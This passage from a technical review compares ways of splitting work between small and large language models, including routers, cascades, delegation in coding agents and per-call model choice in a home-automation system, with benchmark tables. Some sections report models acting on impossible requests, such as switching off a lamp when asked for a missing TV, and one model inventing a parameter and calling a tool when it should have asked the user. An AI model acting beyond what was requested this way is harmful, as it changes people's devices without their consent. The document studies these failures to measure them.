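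The accuracy gap is uncertain. With 60 prompts, a measured accuracy of 78% or 79% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 66% to 87%. One person labelled all the prompts, and nine of Qwen2.5-3B's 13 errors in the first experiment involved mixed tasks that could reasonably have been labelled differently. Some errors would be harmless because two labels can send a request to the same model. The small models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had no task-specific training, so a newer or fine-tuned one would probably do better.

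Qwen2.5-3B output a confidence of 1.0 for all 60 answers, right or wrong, which is a more serious problem for a cascade. Johnson and Lee recommend using Qwen2.5-3B as the main router with DeepSeek-V3 as a fallback for hard cases, but Qwen2.5-3B's confidence scores can't identify those cases.

The cost claim holds only for busy systems. Johnson and Lee count the small model as free per request, but renting the T4 costs about $0.75 an hour, or $18 a day. DeepSeek-V3 cost 3.4 cents for 400 requests, so the shop's 10,000 daily emails would cost 85 cents. Speed is also a concern, because people lose their train of thought if they wait more than a second, and a router that takes a second leaves no time for the model to answer.

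### Can a router see difficulty?

A basic objection to routing is that judging whether a request is too hard for a small model can be as hard as answering it. "Does this lid fit the older kettle?" looks as simple as "Where is my order?", but answering it may require detailed product knowledge. Independent benchmarks largely support this objection for single questions, although routers can still save money.

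In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 20 small open models of about 7B parameters answer questions from 15 datasets, then tested how well routers chose among the models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the resulting averages.

| Way of choosing the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| Always the best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
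| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A correct model for each question, whenever one exists | 91.6% |

The best router gained about four points over the best single model. That is three quarters of what a router could gain by knowing which dataset a question came from, but only a sixth of what it could gain by choosing perfectly. On questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the leading routers chose a model that answered correctly less than a quarter of the time.

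Better methods have hardly narrowed the gap between routers and perfect routing. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five, which included simple nearest-neighbour lookup, differed by an average of 0.22 points. Even the best fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of perfect routing. Questions that few models could answer made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of this shortfall.

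The methods often chose different models, on up to 70% of questions in one benchmark, but their accuracy was nearly the same because switching from one method to another lost about as many correct answers as it gained. They seem to learn which models are good in general and on broad topics, and to guess beyond that. Some of the shortfall could be luck, since one of many models may guess right by chance. But when the researchers sampled each model's answer ten times and counted the majority result, 93% of the shortfall remained.

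A shortage of training data doesn't explain the gap either. The researchers expanded the training set from 23,000 to 302,000 questions, used a larger encoder and fine-tuned it for routing. Together, these changes raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points, which left the routers about 13 points below what perfect choices would achieve. *The Routing Plateau* suggests giving routers evidence from an attempt at the question, such as part of a model's answer. Cascades already use this kind of evidence.

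An imperfect router can still save money. In a second test, Li and colleagues had routers choose among 13 large models with widely different prices. The best router matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the strongest single model, at 31.7% lower cost. It groups similar questions and has no neural network to train. FrugalGPT and Hybrid LLM saved little or nothing unless their accuracy fell below GPT-5's. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% lower than GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models.

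*RouterArena* reports similar savings. It compared 12 routers, three of them commercial, on 8,400 questions. Two cost about 35% less than always using the strongest model available to them and lost less than 2% in accuracy. Most of the others cost nearly as much as always using that model, because they sent it too many questions. One cost 3.8 times as much and was no more accurate. RouteLLM ranked first of 11 for keeping its costs near the minimum but tenth for accuracy relative to what its models could achieve.

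Many routers also switched to a different model when the researchers paraphrased a question or added typing errors, although the difficulty hadn't changed. Two customers with the same question might therefore get different models because one of them made a typing error.

These benchmarks consist mostly of exam-style questions, and customer messages may be easier to route. Routers distinguish fairly well between different kinds of request, such as the shop's "damaged item" and "legal threat." They would have more trouble picking out the one damaged-item complaint in fifty that involves an unusual warranty. The price gap between cheap and expensive models has also widened since these tests, so an owner whose cheap model can handle most of the traffic could save far more than a third.

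### Confident mistakes

A cascade avoids some of this guesswork because it decides whether to use the large model after the small one has answered. The objection is that a confident wrong answer looks the same as an easy right one, so the system never sends that request to the large model.

Confidence is still informative enough to be useful. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from eight models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, and tested them on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and code. In the two-model cascades, the first model's confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 63% to 80% of the time. At equal budgets, these cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing a third model added at most 0.43 points and usually lowered accuracy slightly on new questions.

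That ranking tells only half the story, because escalation helps only if the large model then gets the answer right. Bouchard derives a formula for the average gain in accuracy over escalating the same number of requests at random:

average gain = S(small) − S(large), where S = p × (1 − p) × (r − ½)

For each model, p is the share of requests it answers correctly, and r is the probability that the small model's confidence is higher on a request the given model gets right than on one it gets wrong. The large model's r also uses the small model's confidence.

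The shop's two models have accuracies of 92% and 96%. If r is 0.75 for the small model and 0.65 for the large one, the gain is 0.0184 − 0.0058 = 0.0126, or 126 fewer errors per 10,000 emails than with random escalation. If the small model's confidence predicted the large model's errors as well as its own, so that r was 0.75 for both, the gain would drop to 88. Both models would then mislabel more of the same escalated emails, and the shop would pay for a second wrong label from Opus.

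Large models often repeat a small model's confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used the decision model Jev to grade texts, with a language model as the fallback. On six of seven test sets, Jev made more mistakes when it was less confident, as a cascade requires. But the fallback shared Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, with an overlap of 80.5% to 92.8%.

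Jev's confident errors never reach the fallback, but in this test the fallback would have got most of those requests wrong too, so the cascade lost little accuracy compared with using the fallback alone. It also couldn't improve on the fallback by much, because Jev was seldom right where the fallback was wrong. Catching errors that both models make requires a check that relies on neither, such as a database lookup or a person reviewing a random sample.

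*Conformal Cascade* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for escalation. The small model produces a set of plausible answers, and a statistical procedure makes the set large enough to include the right answer at a chosen rate. If the set contains only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it escalates the request. This limits how often errors get through on average, but the system can't tell which accepted answers are wrong, because the only answer in a set can still be incorrect.

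### Time limits for coding agents

A coding agent can take an hour over one task, and its work often comes with a test. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, studied a cascade on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. It works as follows:

1. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model with 30B parameters, works on the problem up to a time limit.
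2. The system runs the task's tests on the result. If they pass, the task is finished.
3. If the tests fail or time runs out, GLM-4.7, with 355B parameters, starts again from the original problem.

The small model alone solved 62% of the easy tasks, 36% of the medium ones and 2% of the hard ones. The large model solved 77%, 68% and 36%. On the 466 tasks with complete records for both models, the cascade used 16.4% less processor time than the large model alone, and 33.5% less on the easy tasks. It solved 73.4% of tasks, compared with 71.2% for the large model alone, because the small model solved a few that the large one did not.

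The saving is modest because the small model fails more than half of all tasks, and each attempt seems to take perhaps a fifth of the processor time of a large-model run, far more than a fortieth. The cascade also takes longer. The average task took 41.6 minutes with the large model alone, 65.5 with a 30-minute limit on the small model, and 84.5 with a 120-minute limit. That is acceptable for work that someone assigns in the evening and reviews in the morning, but not for a programmer waiting for the result.

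Zhou and colleagues also simulated a router that knew each task's difficulty rating. It would have saved 17.9%, barely more than the cascade, so they argue that building a trained router may not be worth the effort. The comparison somewhat favors the cascade, because the simulated router knew only whether a task was easy, medium or hard, and many failed attempts by the small model reduced its savings. A router that knew exactly which tasks the small model would solve could save considerably more, though the benchmarks suggest nobody can build one yet.

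The tests may also matter more than the time limit. The largest saving came with the 120-minute limit, which cut no attempt short because no run was allowed to last longer than that. The system escalated a task because the attempt failed the benchmark's own tests, which check for exactly the right fix. Programmers seldom have such tests before they fix a problem. With weaker tests, the system would accept some bad fixes instead of escalating. Zhou and colleagues calculated all these results from recordings of each model working alone, with one attempt per task, and didn't run the cascade itself.

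### Leaving the large model in charge

*Delegent*, a system from the University of Waterloo, reverses the arrangement. Gu and Lin (2026) built it on Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents. The frontier model receives every task, plans the work, decides which parts are easy and hands those to a small model. The small model searches the code, reads files, runs tests and returns a short report. The frontier model reads the report, makes the important changes and produces the final result.

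Delegating work to a small model saves money by keeping the frontier model's history short. If a small model reads thirty files and reports back in 150 words, the frontier model doesn't have to keep those files in its history for the rest of the task. The frontier model receives a short instruction with this explanation and directions to delegate investigation and testing, take few steps itself, and check any reported fact that a fix depends on.

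Gu and Lin tested the system with GPT-6.1 Sol as the frontier model on 50 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs.

| | Sol alone | With Qwen3.8-27B | With MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, of 50 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Frontier-model cost per task | $2.11 | $0.70 | $0.71 |
| Frontier-model calls per task | 176 | 47 | 48 |

With Qwen3.8-27B, the cost was $0.81, or 38% of the original, including the small model at commercial prices. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a small loss of quality, but two other coding sets show the same pattern. Over all 175 tasks, Sol solved 138 both alone and with Qwen's help. It also answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly both ways, and with Qwen's help it did so at 41% of the frontier-model cost.

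Working alone on 30 of the DeepSWE programming tasks, the small model Qwen3.8-27B solved five, and MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop, solved none. A cascade would have escalated nearly all of these tasks, but both models could find code and run tests. Their errors are also easier to catch than in a cascade, because the frontier model reads every report they send before acting on it.

Much of the saving comes from the instruction rather than the small model. Claude Code already delegates work, by default to other copies of the frontier model. Adding the instruction while Sol still did all the work cut the cost to 60% of the original. Also replacing the copies with a small model cut it to a third of the original. Without the instruction, Sol delegated less carefully and solved only 22 tasks with MiniCPM5-2B as its helper.

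Savings may be smaller with other frontier models. Claude Opus 5.5 plans more before it acts and takes far fewer steps, so it has less routine work to hand over. With a small model's help, its cost on DeepSWE fell only to 69% of its cost alone, though it solved an average of 38 tasks instead of 34.

Delegation also slows tasks down. With Qwen3.8-27B, the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25, and short coding tasks took about twice as long. Delegation also saves less money on short tasks. When Sol alone needed fewer than 25 calls, delegation typically cut the frontier-model cost only to about 60% of its original level, and it raised that cost on 11% of these tasks. The shop's kettle complaint takes five calls, so a frontier model would have little to hand over.

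## Which of an agent's calls can a small model take over?

Small open models can probably take over most of an agent's calls, but not yet those that write code. The best evidence comes from a home-automation system in which researchers tested each kind of call separately. The tests were too small to show that small models match large ones on calls that don't involve writing code. The researchers also found that some small models act when they should do nothing, a fault that average accuracy hides.

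### The argument from narrow calls

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich et al., 2025) argues that developers use large general models for jobs that don't need them. Most calls inside an agent are narrow and repetitive. Detailed instructions confine the model to a small part of what it can do, and the surrounding code usually expects the answer in one fixed format. A small model fine-tuned on that one job should therefore be good enough, and a large model can handle the few calls that need general reasoning or open conversation. The paper defines a small model as one that runs on a consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant roughly under 10B parameters.

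The paper also outlines how to switch to small models using training data from the agent's regular use. The developer logs the agent's calls, removes private data, groups similar calls, and fine-tunes a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

The paper contains no experiments, and its main numbers are borrowed or estimated. The claim that serving a 7B model involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than serving a model of 70B to 175B comes from a survey and several web articles. The claim doesn't cover prices, and its range roughly matches the ratio of the models' sizes, which is 10 to 25. Total size is a poorer guide for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Inkling has 975B parameters but uses 41B per token, only about six times as many as a dense 7B model.

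"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates the share of calls that small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. These estimates are based on the agents' designs, not on tests with a small model running in any of them.

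Belcak and colleagues partly accept the objection that a specialised small model is harder to keep in constant use than a large one that many customers share. They consider it unsettled whether this cancels the saving. For the online shop it would, because 10,000 emails a day are far too few to keep a rented processor busy.

Nvidia, where the paper originated, promised to publish all replies to it. Its page shows one friendly letter from July 2025 and a note about a backlog. More serious objections have appeared elsewhere, and they concern whole tasks rather than single calls. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models of 4B to 32B parameters on search and programming tasks. The 4B model succeeded about 90% as often as the 32B model on tasks that take a person up to six seconds, but only about 21% as often on the longest tasks,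 which take up to an hour.

Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, object that savings per call are misleading because an agent that fails has to start again. On a 100-step task, a 1.7B model used almost four times as much energy per completed task as an 8B model. These findings are consistent with the claim that small models can handle single narrow calls, but they limit how many such calls in a row a developer can safely hand over.

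Tian and colleagues, who support the use of small models, consider them sufficient for most of a personal assistant's work but see a substantial gap in programming from vague instructions. They also warn that a 4B model lacks the broad knowledge that helps a large model recover from errors, so the software around it has to catch its mistakes.

### Five kinds of call in one system

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* tests the argument on Wactorz, an open-source system that controls connected devices in homes and offices through a program called Home Assistant. Wactorz calls a language model at five call sites, and any one request passes through only some of them:

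1. Intent: the model decides whether the user wants to control a device now, manage the system's settings, set up a lasting rule, or do something else. (36 test cases)
2. Settings: for a request about settings, the model picks one of ten labels, such as "list devices" or "create automation". (28 cases)
3. Device control: the model turns a request such as "turn off the TV" into commands, using a list of every device in the building. (116 cases)
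4. Planning: the model writes a specification for a lasting rule, including the exact devices and times. (50 cases)
5. Code generation: the model writes Python code for rules that need custom logic. (50 cases)

Nine models were each run once on all 280 cases, which came from two real installations, a household and an office. Seven were small open models in 4-bit form, run on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The other two were the hosted models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In device control, a single unrequested action counted as a failure. Code passed if it compiled and defined the required functions, which doesn't guarantee that it works. The table gives the percentage of cases each model got right, rounded to the nearest whole number.

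| Model | Intent | Settings | Device control | Planning | Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50 | 71 | 34 | 8 | 24 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61 | 79 | 62 | 30 | 36 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92 | 93 | 51 | 52 | 38 | 58 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 83 | 89 | 56 | 46 | 34 | 57 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 92 | 96 | 82 | 50 | 80 | 79 |
| Gemma4 12B | 86 | 89 | 96 | 76 | 84 | 88 |
| Gemma4 26B | 92 | 96 | 95 | 88 | 80 | 91 |
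| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 94 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 93 | 99 | 84 | 100 | 95 |

A model's score at one call site doesn't reliably predict its score at another. Qwen3.5 4B matches Gemma4 26B at recognising intent but gets only half of the device-control cases right, fewer than Qwen3.5 2B. Haiku 4.5 is worse at recognising intent than five of the seven local models but much better than all of them at writing code. Some of the gap between the two open families may come from quantization, because Google trained these Gemma versions to work at 4 bits, while the Qwen models were compressed after training.

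Even Sonnet 5 usually failed to decline planning requests that the installation couldn't support, such as a rule that needs a missing sensor. It correctly declined one of five such requests, and Gemma4 26B declined four.

None of the small models was trained on Wactorz. Belcak and colleagues assume that developers will fine-tune a small model for each job, so the study may underestimate what small models can do.

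### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

The researchers compared Gemma4 26B, the best local model overall, with each hosted model, using only the cases where one was right and the other wrong. If two models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that is right in such a case. The p-value is the probability that equally good models would produce a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. A difference is usually called significant if p is below 0.05.

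| Call site | Only Gemma right / only Haiku 4.5 right | p | Only Gemma right / only Sonnet 5 right | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 4 / 0 | 0.125 | 1 / 2 | 1.000 |
| Settings | 1 / 0 | 1.000 | 2 / 1 | 1.000 |
| Device control | 6 / 4 | 0.754 | 0 / 5 | 0.062 |
| Planning | 5 / 2 | 0.453 | 7 / 5 | 0.774 |
| Code | 1 / 8 | 0.039 | 0 / 10 | 0.002 |

At four of the five sites, there was no statistically significant difference between Gemma4 26B and either hosted model. In code generation, Gemma4 26B got 40 of 50 cases right, Haiku 4.5 got 47, and Sonnet 5 got all 50.

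The device-control result shows why the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two models are equally good. Gemma4 26B got six of the 116 cases wrong and Sonnet 5 got one wrong. They disagreed on five cases, and Sonnet 5 was right every time. If each model were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, the probability of all five cases favoring the same model would be 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625, just over the significance threshold. This is the most lopsided split possible with five disagreements, so no split could have been significant. A sixth disagreement in Sonnet 5's favor would have made the difference significant, with p = 0.031. The researchers attribute the result to too few cases, and Sonnet 5 is probably the better model at this site.

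The planning result is even less precise. Gemma4 26B scored four points higher than Sonnet 5, but a rough 95% interval runs from about 10 points worse to 18 points better. To show that two models are practically equal, a developer has to choose the largest acceptable gap and test enough cases to rule out a larger one. At the observed rate of disagreement in device control, measuring the gap to within two points would take about 400 cases.

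The researchers picked Gemma4 26B as the best of seven models on the same cases they then used for the paired tests, so its results look slightly better than they should. They also ran ten tests, which makes it more likely that one looks significant by chance. A strict correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.005. The gap to Sonnet 5 in code generation is still significant at that level, but the gap to Haiku 4.5 isn't.

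The code errors were concentrated in certain parts of Wactorz. Its "subscribe" function, for example, works only without the keyword "await", which Python programmers normally put before calls of this kind. Gemma4 26B got five of seven "subscribe" cases right and two of four for a similar function, "window", while both hosted models got all of them right. Gemma4 matched the hosted models on five of the twelve kinds of code, mostly those closer to ordinary Python. It therefore seems weak at following unfamiliar rules that contradict common habits, even when the prompt explains them with examples. Fine-tuning might help, but the study didn't include it.

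### Acting on impossible requests

In 77 of the 116 device-control cases, the system could do what was requested. The other 39 involved a device that the building didn't have, so the correct answer was an empty list of commands. The table shows the two groups separately for the four weakest models, with counts calculated from the study's results.

| Model | Possible requests carried out correctly, of 77 | Impossible requests acted on, of 39 | Overall accuracy |
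|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0 | 0 | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 59 | 26 | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 20 | 0 | 50.9% |
| Gemma4 E2B | 60 | 34 | 56.0% |

Gemma4 E2B acted on 87.2% of the impossible requests, even though the prompt warns that "Acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing" and gives an example of an impossible request, turning off a television in a building without one. Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list in all 116 cases. This was right for a third of them, but the model didn't show any sign that it could tell possible requests from impossible ones. Qwen3.5 4B was also too cautious. It returned an empty list for 56 of the 77 possible requests, but got 20 of the other 21 right.

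The average also depends on the share of impossible requests, which is a third in this test and probably far lower in an ordinary home. If it were 2%, Gemma4 E2B's accuracy would rise from 56% to about 77%, and Qwen3.5 4B's would fall from 51% to about 27%. Gemma4 E2B would then look fairly good, but when asked for a device that isn't there, it would still operate the wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. A developer therefore needs to measure accuracy on possible and impossible requests separately, especially if the devices include door locks.

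Larger models make these mistakes too, though less often. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) offered models only irrelevant tools, and leading models still called one about 20% of the time and open models up to 37.5%. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made some useless tool calls and missed some useful ones.

A larger model from the same family does not reliably fix the problem either. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on simulated smart homes. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 32B rejected 69% of invalid commands for a single device, while the 72B version rejected 36%.

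Adjusting how readily a model calls tools mostly trades missed calls against false ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 300 requests that needed a tool and 300 that didn't. The model failed to act on 56 of the first group and wrongly acted on 90 of the second. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it readier to act, it made seven more correct calls and 20 more false ones. In one case, a user wanted a temperature reading from a network but didn't say for what period. The adjusted model should have asked, but it made up a period and called the tool.

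In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), reasoning before acting nearly eliminated unnecessary tool calls but led to more missed ones, and no wording of the prompt avoided this trade-off.

### Why a list of valid names isn't enough

One remedy is to restrict the model to devices that exist. In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break a set of rules, such as a list of valid device names, and the model picks from the remaining tokens. This guarantees output that other programs can read.

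Rules that allow only valid device names would have prevented few of the wrong actions in the home-automation study. The models issued 70 commands in response to impossible requests, and 53 of them (76%) named a real device in the building. For example, when someone asked for a television that wasn't there, the model switched off a lamp. The lamp is on the list of valid names, so the rules would have allowed the command.

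The other 17 commands named devices that didn't exist, and most would probably have failed harmlessly. Without an option to do nothing, the rules would have forced the model to pick a real device, turning a harmless error into a wrong action.

Including that option doesn't solve the problem. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 4B parameters in English and Korean, with ten tools and the option "None". One condition let the model write anything on a single line, while another restricted it to the ten tool names and "None". For the 0.6B model in English, the restriction raised the share of correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but lowered the share of correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%.

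In some other cases, the restriction increased the number of correct refusals. Lee checked 698 of the answers it had corrected and found that 545 had been unreadable before, so the restriction had mostly fixed their form. Compared with completely unrestricted answers, correct refusals fell significantly in four of the six combinations of model and language and rose significantly in none.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same limit for complete tool calls. Constrained decoding did not help models that already wrote valid calls. It raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls by 15.5 points but its share of correct calls by only 5.5. The models' accuracy at declining to call a tool ranged from 46% to 91.5%.

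Constrained decoding is still worth using, because other software can't act on output it can't parse. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) recommends pairing it with a 3B or 4B model as the cheapest reliable way to get structured output. For errors of meaning, it recommends a larger model or a better prompt.

### Choosing the models in advance

In a system like Wactorz, the developer can set a model for each call site in the configuration. This setup needs no router because the call site determines the kind of call, but it can't send an unusually hard request to a stronger model.

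Sending all 280 test cases to Sonnet 5 cost $12.13 and gave 95.4% accuracy. Using Sonnet 5 only for planning and code, and the best local model at each of the other sites, cost $2.15 and gave 93.9%. Most of the saving came from device control, whose long device list made it the most expensive site. Using the best local model at every site gave 91.8% with no charge per call, though this leaves out the cost of the machine.

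The researchers then tried three arrangements on one of the two installations. A person judged whether each request had the intended effect, whether anything else had changed, and whether the reply was true.

| | Every call hosted | Only planning and code hosted | Every call local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate commands and refusals | 25 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 24 of 26 |
| Lasting rules | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
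| All requests except three | 39 of 43 | 39 of 43 | 35 of 43 |
| Cost of hosted calls | $2.47 | $0.70 | $0 |

Hosting only the two generating calls succeeded as often as hosting every call, at 28% of the cost. These figures exclude three requests that hit faults elsewhere in the software. With those included, hosting every call succeeded on 40 of 46 requests, and hosting only the two generating calls succeeded on 39.

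The cheaper arrangement also got some requests right that the expensive one got wrong. When every call went to a hosted model, the system treated "in two minutes turn off the livingroom lights" as conversation and did nothing. Asked to turn on the living-room lights when the door opened, it switched on every light in the house, while the arrangements with local models replied that there was no door sensor.

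As in the offline tests, equal totals don't prove equal quality. The trial covered one framework and one installation, and the only judge knew which arrangement was running. The researchers note that immediate commands scored about four points lower on a local model, as the offline test had predicted, but in the trial that difference came from a single request. The trial also showed that code generation matters less in practice than its share of the test cases suggests, because Wactorz handled several requests with ready-made recipes instead of calling a model to write code.

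Speed is a bigger obstacle for immediate commands. Gemma4 26B recognised intent in 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.9 for Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Sonnet 5. But it took 10.1 seconds on average for device control, while Haiku took 2.5 and Sonnet 3.2. Someone who asks for the lights to go off would wait about ten seconds, and probably longer on a machine weaker than the DGX Spark.

Part of that wait may be avoidable. Wactorz puts the user's request before the device list, which is more than 20,000 tokens long, so a prompt cache can't reuse the list. Putting the list first would let the cache reuse it. It would also lower the bill for the hosted model, since Anthropic charged full price for nearly all of these tokens.

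Falling prices further weaken the financial case for local models. The 280 cases cost $3.06 on Haiku 4.5 and would cost about 40 cents at Haiku 5.5's prices, allowing for its higher token count but not for thinking tokens. The study didn't test Haiku 5.5, so its accuracy at these sites is unknown.

### Splitting one job into several calls

Assigning models in advance saves money in Wactorz because its five calls do different jobs and would be made anyway. Adding calls so that a cheap model can handle some of them can increase the cost. Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, gave 135 programming tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. In one arrangement, Opus wrote the code in a single call. In another, Haiku planned the work, Opus wrote the code, and Haiku reviewed it and produced the final version.

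The three-call arrangement cost 27% more than the single Opus call, took 2.6 times as long, and solved 8.1 percentage points fewer tasks. Opus still wrote code for every task, and this made up 93% of the cost. The planning and reviewing added text for each model to read and write, and the weaker model made the final decision. When Opus filled all three roles, the arrangement cost more than three times as much as a single call and solved no more tasks.

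*Dr. MAS* (2026) had better results with the stronger model as the checker. In its search system, a 7B model verified the work while 3B models searched and wrote the answers. Accuracy was almost the same as with 7B models in every role, and cost fell 41.8%.

Zettl and Gosmar also found that a coding task's difficulty matters more than whether it involves code. Working alone, Haiku 5.5 solved 98.7% of the tasks that asked for a single function, at about a thirtieth of Opus's cost per solved task. On tasks that asked for a whole class (several functions that share data), it solved 52.5%, compared with 90.2% for Opus. When the kind of task is known in advance, a developer can give each kind its own call site and send the single functions to the cheap model.

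## How far can a small model carry a task of many steps?

A model that does well on each individual call can still fail a task that requires many calls. In tests, small open models handle a single tool call reliably and two in a row fairly reliably. A 4B model trained for customer service finished most airline, retail and telecom cases, which can take a dozen turns or more. But small models failed most tasks that required them to search a large collection of documents for the rules, or to keep to several constraints until the end.

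### How errors compound

Suppose that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, that its mistakes are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. Then

probability of finishing n steps = pⁿ

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | Steps until success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% | 7 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 69 |
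| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 693 |

Gemma4 26B handled 95% of the device-control requests in the home-automation study, a good score for single commands. At that rate, the thirty actions in the shop's old warehouse program would all succeed in only about one run in five.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task can be at a chosen success rate s:

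n = ln s ÷ ln p

Cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 1% lets a model handle tasks about five times as long. Raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99% doubles the feasible length, though the difference between those two models would be hard to detect in a test of a hundred single calls.

### Where independence fails

Real errors aren't independent, and Sinha and colleagues show one way they make each other more likely. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without thinking first. All but the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake before turn 15 in more than half of its runs. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it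 would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong. The larger that share, the more new errors the model made at turn 100, and the effect was no weaker in larger models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the old answers from the prompt also helped.

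Among models that were all nearly perfect on the first turn, the larger ones stayed accurate for more turns. A developer who tests a small model only on single calls can therefore miss its main weakness.

A model that repairs its own mistakes can finish more long tasks. If a model with 95% success per step repairs half of its mistakes, its effective rate is 97.5%, and its chance of finishing thirty steps rises from 21% to 47%. In Gu and Lin's programming tests, GPT-6.1 Sol made 176 calls on the average task and solved 29 of 50. Without such repairs, it would have needed to get 99.7% of its calls right to solve that many. It probably makes mistakes more often than that and fixes them when a program fails a test.

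*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers on long tasks, finds that models correct themselves much better with outside evidence of this kind than by rereading their own reasoning. It calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In one of its examples, models had to run a simulated vending-machine business for a long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly linked to how full the model's context was. An average describes such results poorly because most runs end either fine or very badly.

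### Thirty tasks of rising difficulty

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on small models. It tested 16 open models with 0.27B to 32B parameters, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5, in 16,542 scored runs. The 30 tasks were divided into six tiers of five, and each tier added one new demand. The models worked on a small invented database with eight simple tools, including tools for searching records, comparing two records and submitting a decision. A run passed only if the model gave the right final answer, made the required tool calls and did nothing forbidden, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist.

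Gemma 4 26B was the best open model overall. The table compares it with GPT-5 on matching runs, with 45 in each tier except the last, which has 49.

| Tier | New demand | Step limit | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Follow instructions without tools | 1 | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| A | Make one tool call | 2 | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| B | Use the result of one call in the next | 4 | 73.3% | 82.2% |
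| C | Choose the next step based on a result | 6 | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| D | Combine sources and resolve conflicts | 8 | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| E | Carry out a long plan under lasting constraints | 10 | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| All | | | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Compounding single-call errors can't fully explain these results, because Gemma failed none of the single calls but more than a quarter of the two-call chains. Passing one call's result to the next and changing course after an unexpected result are separate skills from making a single call.

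The averages are equal because Gemma's lead in the easiest tier, A0, offsets GPT-5's leads in B and E. Gemma's lead there comes from a single task. GPT-5 failed all nine attempts to summarise an incident report, mostly because it used technical terms that the keyword check didn't match. Karmakar and Chatterjee consider this a real failure, since smaller models passed the same check. Without A0, the average of the remaining five tiers would be about 53% for Gemma and 57% for GPT-5. Neither average would help a shop choose a model, because its kettle complaint resembles tiers B and C, while the warehouse job has three times as many steps as tier E allows.

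Only the single-call tier shows formal equality, meaning that the data rule out a gap of more than ten points between the two models. In tier B, GPT-5 could be as much as 24 points better, or Gemma as much as 7. In tiers C and D, either model could be more than ten points better. The 45 runs consist of nine attempts at each of five tasks, so a model that always fails one task loses 20 points.

### The smallest model that is reliable enough

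For each tier, Karmakar and Chatterjee looked for the smallest open model that reached a target success rate. A model qualified only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above the target.

| Tier | 60% target | 70% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, no tools | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 0.6B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
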